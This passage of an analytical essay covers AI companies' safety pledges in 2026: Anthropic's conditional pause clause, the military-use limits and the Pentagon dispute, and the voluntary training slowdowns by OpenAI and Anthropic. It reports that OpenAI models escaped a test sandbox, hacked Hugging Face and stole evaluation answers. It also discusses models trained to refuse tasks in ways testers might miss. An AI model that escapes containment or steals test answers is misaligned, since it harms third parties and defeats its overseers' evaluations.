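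Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors and has no financial stake in the company, learn of these decisions afterwards. They must give explicit approval beforehand if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable anyway. This is a real check on using competition to justify accepting a risk, but the policy does not require the board or the Trust to approve a finding that Anthropic has lost its lead.

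The Trust's other powers are limited. The board must consult it about changes to the policy but can approve them without its consent. The Trust can now request an outside review, but it did not do so for the August 2026 risk report, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) also concludes from the company's share filing that its founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. He interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If the people who judge whether the company still has a lead found that it did, they would therefore be putting its central business plan on hold.

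Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and the policy forbids retaliation against them. But a violation would be hard to prove here, because the policy doesn't say how many months make a lead significant or how to measure the lead. An employee might think the company is eight months ahead while an executive thinks it is two. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

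The policy requires Anthropic to report what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards if it judges that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk and justifies its own work partly by what competitors are doing. The report would give the public some of the evidence about whether Anthropic is ahead, but the company may redact it. Anthropic has no similar duty to publish an estimate when it stops believing that it is ahead.

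In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which may well be true. Competition, which is the reason the promise can lapse, therefore also makes it harder for the public to judge whether it should.

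Anthropic could make the clause easier to check by naming in advance a measure of its lead, a minimum number of months and an outside body to confirm the result. The company would probably object that no index of AI capability is reliable enough to fix years ahead, and its trouble with earlier thresholds supports that objection. Publishing the size of the lead could also do harm, since better information about rivals often raises the risk of disaster in the 2013 racing model. An outside body could avoid this by examining several companies' unreleased models in confidence and announcing only whether the promise still applied. METR assessed only Anthropic, so it could judge how fast the company was moving but not the size of its lead.

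## Limits on military use of AI

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but refused to drop two limits on how the American military could use its models. The government punished it for refusing. Three competitors had already loosened their limits on military use: OpenAI in January 2024, Meta in November 2024 and Google in February 2025. These limits restrict what customers may do with a model, so a company can keep them without slowing its research, though it may lose contracts.

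| Company | Original limit | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"; no "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | Human oversight and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |
| OpenAI | No use for "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No using the service to harm people or to "develop or use weapons" |
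| Meta | No use of its Llama models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The same ban, with an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors |
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Unchanged |

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven, a Pentagon program begun in 2017, used image recognition to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology under a contract that its managers told staff was worth only about $9 million. After the work became widely known inside the company in early 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract. Within a week, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that included the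 two limits in the table.

The weapons pledge still allowed Google to do many kinds of military work. Pichai wrote that the company would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The pledge might also have allowed a system with many uses that helped to injure people, as long as that was not its "principal purpose". But in October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required security certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

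In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China was indirectly benefiting the Chinese military. Google still kept the pledge for almost six more years.

Google removed both limits on 4 February 2025. In a blog post about the new principles that day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape, and that democracies should lead in AI. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. They did not explain how the ban on weapons had hindered democracies in this competition.

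Much else had changed since 2018. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had won shares of another Pentagon cloud program, worth up to $9 billion in total. OpenAI and Meta had loosened their rules, so Google was giving up business that its competitors could take. Trump had returned to office and DeepSeek had released R1 two weeks earlier. Hassabis and Manyika may well have believed what they wrote about global competition, but Google also had strong commercial and political reasons to drop the pledge then.

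### OpenAI's ban on military use

OpenAI rewrote its usage policies on 10 January 2024, and The Intercept reported two days later that the ban on "military and warfare" had disappeared. The company said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. A spokesman said some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fitted the company's mission. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said the old wording had amounted to a blanket ban, and that many people thought it ruled out uses they would welcome.

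It was reasonable to complain that OpenAI's ban on military use was too broad, because it also covered harmless uses, such as a chatbot that helps veterans fill in forms. But OpenAI could have listed these as exceptions. Instead it removed the whole category, which also allowed work closer to combat. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, to improve systems that defend against drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI presented the Anduril work as purely defensive, but whether it complied with the remaining ban on developing weapons depends on whether a system for stopping drones is a weapon.

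OpenAI did not mention a rival state when it explained in January 2024 why it had lifted its ban on military use. In October, its statement on national security said democracies should keep the lead in AI, and Google used very similar language four months later. This argument came too late to have been OpenAI's public reason for lifting the ban, but it helped to justify the military work that followed.

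### Meta and Llama

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes run by the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that the army had no permission to use its models. But anyone can download Llama, so Meta had no practical way to stop the researchers.

Three days later, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, argued that America and other democracies would benefit if American open models succeeded over Chinese ones.

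Meta must have started preparing before the Reuters report appeared. It could hardly have recruited more than a dozen companies over a weekend, and on the day of the announcement Scale AI presented a version of Llama that it had already adapted for military use. The dates still suggest that Meta was reacting to the report, which may have influenced when and how it announced the decision.

Of the three companies, Meta had the best argument that foreign competition justified loosening its limit. Its ban stopped American contractors, who had to respect the licence, but Chinese military researchers could ignore it. This argument applies only to models that anyone can download, because a company that runs its model on its own servers or supplies it under contract can enforce its terms much better.

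### Anthropic and the Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had worked closely with the military before the dispute. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

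In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

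Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

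Amodei refused a day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He defended the limit on domestic surveillance by arguing that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life on a scale the law did not foresee. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to control them. The Pentagon had not accepted his offer to help improve that reliability.

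In the same statement, Amodei strongly supported competing with China. He opened by calling for the use of AI to defeat America's "autocratic adversaries". He said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and had argued for export controls on chips. He could hold these views and keep both limits because neither limit gave China an obvious advantage. Surveillance of Americans does little to help the United States compete with China, and Claude would be no more reliable if China built autonomous weapons. The limit on weapons would be harder to keep if America were losing a war to such weapons, a situation Anthropic has not faced.

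The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what the limits prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, according to DW. If that was true, the limits would have restricted the military little in the near term, and the main disagreement was over who should set them. But when Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, he did not address Amodei's point that some of it is legal.

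At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In their posts, the two men accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military and of endangering American lives, but neither mentioned China.

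The two sides nevertheless kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest contract wording that "we are very close here". In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published the next day, Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the military had replaced it. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked memo in which he had called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon agreement "safety theater".

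Anthropic had insisted on limits that went further than the law. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but the contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes, and its limit on autonomous weapons applied where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The government can loosen a limit like that by changing the law or policy, without asking the company. OpenAI soon amended the agreement to prohibit domestic surveillance, but sceptics thought the wording was vague enough to allow some, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*.

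### The case against a supplier setting terms

The government's argument begins with democratic control. Voters elect the president who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws of war into American law, but Anthropic is unelected. A private company that forbids lawful uses is replacing the judgement of elected officials with its own, and another supplier might do so for worse reasons.

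Michael added a practical argument in the four-page memorandum justifying the designation, writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Commanders can't plan an operation around a supplier they might not be able to reach. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

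Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, put the argument more moderately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought the military faced too much uncertainty if a supplier it relied on kept control over lawful uses.

The fear of sabotage was the weakest part of the case. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. The two limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The Pentagon also had each new version tested before approving it for operations. A company could still train a model to refuse certain tasks in ways that testers might miss, but the government admitted that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies'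 models.

The argument about democratic control is stronger, but it mainly supports choosing another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do. The argument does not explain why the government had to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated civilian work.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic challenged one designation before Lin in San Francisco and the other directly in the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company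 against interfering with military supplies during a war.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that the two limits had been in place for two years while officials praised the company, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. In his memorandum, Michael had counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Lin also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the law, which covers adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Her ruling permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI suppliers.

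On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of its opinions on regulating AI (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also relied on restrictions trained into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, dissented.

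The courts were applying different laws to different designations, so both rulings can stand. But they disagree about motive. Lin concluded that Anthropic was punished mainly for its public statements, while the appeals court attributed the punishment to Anthropic's position on the contract. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's view, because he made the threat conditional on the contract term. The insults in the two posts and the ban on all business with military contractors are better evidence for Lin's view. The two causes are hard to separate because Anthropic announced its refusal publicly.

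Trump's ban on civilian agencies using Claude and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic have no force while Lin's ruling stands, but the company remains excluded from the Pentagon's own work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on 20 November, Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

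### What keeping the limits cost

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with fears or doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had a reason to stress these losses in court, and Lin's order in March prevented some of them.

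The government also narrowed its own measures, which reduced the damage. While defending the designation before Lin, the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. This contradicted Hegseth's announcement. In April, press reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Claude Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

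The refusal also brought in customers. Within days Claude topped Apple's download chart, according to Axios, and the Center for AI Safety put the number of new users at more than a million a day. Amodei could not have counted on this when he refused. The new users made Anthropic's losses smaller than the government's threats suggested, but they do not show that Anthropic gained overall by refusing.

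### What the companies' staff did

About 5 percent of Google's workforce signed the Maven letter in 2018, and the company gave up the contract. Later protests achieved less. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The next month nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, also about 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Google dropped its weapons pledge nine months later.

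During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, staff at rival companies signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse the same demands. By the day of the deadline, more than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon that night. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement in March. OpenAI had amended it by then, but customers and commentators had also complained, so we can't tell how much its staff contributed to the change.

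In Lin's case, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief saying that the punishment would discourage the people who understood AI best from discussing its dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the appeals court, in a personal capacity. For late April, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic, including that one, and only one supporting the government, which Thayer filed.

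The signers in 2026 were well under 1 percent of Google's staff, a much smaller share than in 2018. Their request was also harder to meet, because their companies would have had to defy a government that had just threatened to cripple a competitor. In 2018 Google's employees had asked it to give up a small contract at a time when many of its competitors had no such work.

### Why Anthropic's limits lasted

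Specific wording helped Anthropic, mainly because its limits were narrow. OpenAI's ban was easy to criticise because it covered so much harmless work. Anthropic had already accepted almost every military use, so it could present its two exceptions as modest and explain each in a few sentences. But Google dropped a pledge that was also fairly specific.

The contract probably mattered more. Google, OpenAI and Meta could change their limits at any time by editing a web page. Anthropic's limits were in the terms of its Pentagon work, and the Pentagon needed the company's agreement to remove them. Anthropic therefore faced a clear decision with a deadline, and everyone would know if it gave in. The contract did not protect Anthropic from retaliation, and it gave the Pentagon a reason to force a decision.

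By late February Amodei had publicly defended the limits in an essay and an interview, so giving them up would have embarrassed him. Lin's ruling suggests that this publicity also made the punishment harsher. Google's pledge had been famous in 2018, but by 2025 few people outside the company were watching it and no customer had publicly demanded its removal, so Google could drop it without appearing to give in.

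There is less evidence about the influence of Anthropic's own staff. The company told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Some employees had joined for that purpose and could easily have found work elsewhere, so Amodei had reason to fear losing them. But they did not prevent the company from rewriting, that same week, its promise to pause. The open letter from staff at Google and OpenAI did not stop OpenAI from making its agreement with the Pentagon.

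Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because their agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and the company had just raised $30 billion from investors. A startup that depended on military contracts could hardly have refused. But Google dropped the limits it had pledged even though it had grown much richer. Its parent company's revenue rose from about $137 billion in 2018 to $350 billion in 2024, and it abandoned the pledge soon afterwards.

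Four companies are too few to isolate one cause, but the contrast with Anthropic's promise to pause is informative because the same leaders made both decisions in the same week. Keeping that promise could have put Anthropic behind other AI developers. The company kept its military limits under severe pressure from Washington, though doing so lost it a customer and angered the government. Those limits did not threaten its position in the race, because it could still train its next model on schedule.

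## The voluntary slowdowns of 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei argued that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and in February Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone. Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their most important training, even though no competitor had agreed to do the same. Unlike limits on military use, such delays can make a company fall behind its competitors.

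### The July statement

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Their one request was that the US government back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

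The signers wanted the ability to slow down later. Their statement isn't a safety commitment, because they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, name a level of danger that should trigger a slowdown, or promise anything themselves. They explained that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They did not name China, and since they mentioned companies and countries together, we can't tell which kind of competition worried them more.

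Many of the signers run the companies or their research. They include Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic also signed. Five months earlier, he had defended dropping the promise to pause because competitors were "blazing ahead". His two positions are consistent because the signers wanted a way to slow everyone at once.

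Some signers added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. In a later version of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,386 signers, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever commented that the plan works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

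Critics accused the signers of virtue signalling, naivety about China and regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit one's own company. They also objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). That objection was hard to answer, given how senior some of the signers were. The signers could reply that a company that stopped alone would fall behind and change little, but within weeks OpenAI had stopped some of its work alone.

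### OpenAI's partial pause

Also in July, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and took the evaluation's answers from one of the platform's databases, according to *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

On 7 August OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

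OpenAI went further in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Meanwhile, the company was doing smaller-scale training and tests to check its safeguards and collect more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as intended.

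OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

The Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI therefore kept at least part of a safety commitment to its own disadvantage, while its rivals were close. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had ranked third in the world on one index only weeks earlier. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic had dropped its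 promise to pause because a careful company might stop while its competitors kept going, which was now OpenAI's position.

OpenAI's two August announcements do not mention China or any competitor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry would eventually have to cooperate on common safety standards, but that OpenAI would act alone until then.

OpenAI had other reasons to pause. Its models had just attacked another company, and it could hardly keep running them in environments that had failed to contain them. It was also losing safety staff, including its head of safety systems, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

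On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Later that month it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. By December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public and among the strongest models available, so OpenAI's caution had not made it fall behind.

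The company decides for itself when it has enough evidence of alignment to resume a run, and it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework when it paused. A future model with the same abilities may therefore not trigger the same response.

### A resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

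Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed how much was at stake. His former colleagues at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. This is the lesser-evil argument, which, as Coxon described it, could apply to OpenAI as easily as to a Chinese company. He was one unhappy employee, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

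Coxon left even though he doubted the world was on track to prevent a global race, unlike Joseph Rotblat, who left when he learned that the rival was far behind. Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American companies, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more likely, but he thought preventing a global race might take a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He urged other researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep their heads down.

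Coxon gave up some stock options that would have vested two months after he left Anthropic, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. The company went public in November, about ten weeks after he left.

### Amodei's plan

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, prompted by AI's growing role in its own development and by the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

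Amodei still thought proposals to pause in 2023 had made little sense. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any great extent, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and researchers can learn from them. He thought an extra year or two for alignment work, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

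This argument helps explain his change of mind, because it depends on what researchers could do with the time, not on how close China is. A critic could reply that the time would have been useful in 2023 too, for example for writing laws and negotiating with China.

His plan had three steps, which he thought need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever others did.
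2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult and need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

In September, Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, openness, which does not slow anything down by itself. The slowdown depended on other companies or governments.

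Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead in AI. That is hard to reconcile with the extra year or two he wanted, because in his November essay he put the usual lead of American companies over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies gave up a year of progress while China did not slow, that lead would be gone. The democracies could get the extra time only by slowing China too, either through an agreement or by denying it chips. Amodei wants to attempt both, and in November he described the third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

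Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), and the head of Google DeepMind agreed the same day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had argued against slowing down. Nvidia sells chips to most of these companies and has an obvious interest in selling them more. But the chief executives who agreed gave up nothing by doing so, and a company can endorse a slowdown in public and keep training at full speed until the others sign an agreement.

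Karpf welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but did not think Amodei or his industry should be in charge of the solution. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and it was about to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might suit a leading company that wants to keep its rivals behind it.

### What the governments did

Neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the proposal at first, according to Parekh. Later in September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. The White House also encouraged further cooperation, and Amodei praised both steps.

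A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. It would work even if both countries kept racing, so it is easy to accept but does nothing to slow them. President Trump rejected joint safety work with China.

On 29 September the White House published a voluntary agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei, it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's earlier commitment to admit outside evaluators. A voluntary accord can help American companies coordinate, since each can see what the others have endorsed. But a company that expects its competitors to ignore the accord has as much reason as before to keep going, and the accord can't reassure anyone about China.

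Chinese commentators had reasons to be wary of Amodei's plan, because it combined an offer to coordinate with a policy of keeping advanced chips out of China. In the moratorium model described earlier, the country that is behind has the most to lose from a pause. That autumn, the state newspaper China Daily was also emphasising how small the gap had become. A country that thinks it is about to catch up may see a slowdown as an attempt to keep it in second place.

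Chinese experts and readers could nevertheless follow the debate closely. The report on 凤凰网 described how OpenAI was changing its security and which training remained on hold. Fudan University, in Shanghai, published a summary of a report on how a pause might work. That report concluded that a company would achieve much less by pausing alone, because it would fall behind without making the world much safer. It proposed that leading companies in several countries pause at the same time, provided that each could verify what the others were doing. This is close to what the American signers had wanted in July. The summary suggests that experts in the two countries could agree on the conditions for a pause, even if their governments did not trust each other enough to meet them. But one university's summary is not evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

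### Anthropic's November measures

On 30 November Anthropic went beyond the first step of its plan and delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay was for at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explained that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. No incident had prompted the delay. According to Lotz, Amodei was prepared to extend it if necessary.

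Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on making future models more capable.

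Anthropic's safety policy does not appear to have required any delay, because its competitors were close and not all of them could show that their models were safe. By delaying, the company did more than it had promised, but since no rule required the delay, Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. Losing six full weeks of progress would therefore endanger Anthropic's position against OpenAI much more than America's position against China.

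The real loss is probably much smaller, because research continues while pretraining is delayed. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though they thought their model slightly understated the effect. Three days is less than 2 percent of a six-month lead.

The 14-day wait may matter more, because it would apply to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept it up while AI took over more of AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using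 the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström called Anthropic's version hopelessly inadequate. He calculated in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that if six more generations of models led to disaster, a 14-day wait for each would give humanity 84 extra days. He objected most to Anthropic's refusal to wait longer unless its competitors did too, since he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally.

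A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic by supposing an 80 percent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, and a 60 percent chance if another company does. On those rough numbers, stopping alone would make the world more dangerous. But the calculation assumes that Anthropic's competitors would carry on unchanged. If Anthropic's example or warnings led governments to slow them, the chance of a good outcome could rise above 80 percent. Those who favour stopping alone are relying on that possibility, and the events of 2026 provide little evidence either way. Anthropic slowed three months after OpenAI did, but both companies had also seen the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's example may not have been the cause.

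| Measure | Cost | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks of that training | Over by 18 August |
| OpenAI holds back its largest training run | Not disclosed | Enough evidence of alignment, as judged by OpenAI |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of that version | A version that meets OpenAI's safety bar |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks, but perhaps only 2 to 3 days of progress | Better security and alignment, as judged by Anthropic; planned for January |
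| Anthropic pauses general releases | Sales of new frontier models | Better filters against misuse |
| Anthropic waits before using a new model to improve others | 14 days of such use for each frontier model | The 14 days pass; Anthropic can also end the experiment |

None of these conditions for ending a slowdown refers to a rival, unlike the clause in Anthropic's safety policy that lapses when the company believes it has lost its lead. But each company judges its own progress, so an executive who feared a competitor could decide a little early that the safeguards were good enough. Freedman expected market pressure and the difficulty of checking alignment to determine how long such efforts lasted.

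### Did the companies slow down for their own benefit?

Lotz pointed out that Anthropic announced its November measures less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, noted in *AI* that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the slowdown to harm the company much. One day's trading in a volatile stock can't show why, but the rise makes the measures look less like a sacrifice.

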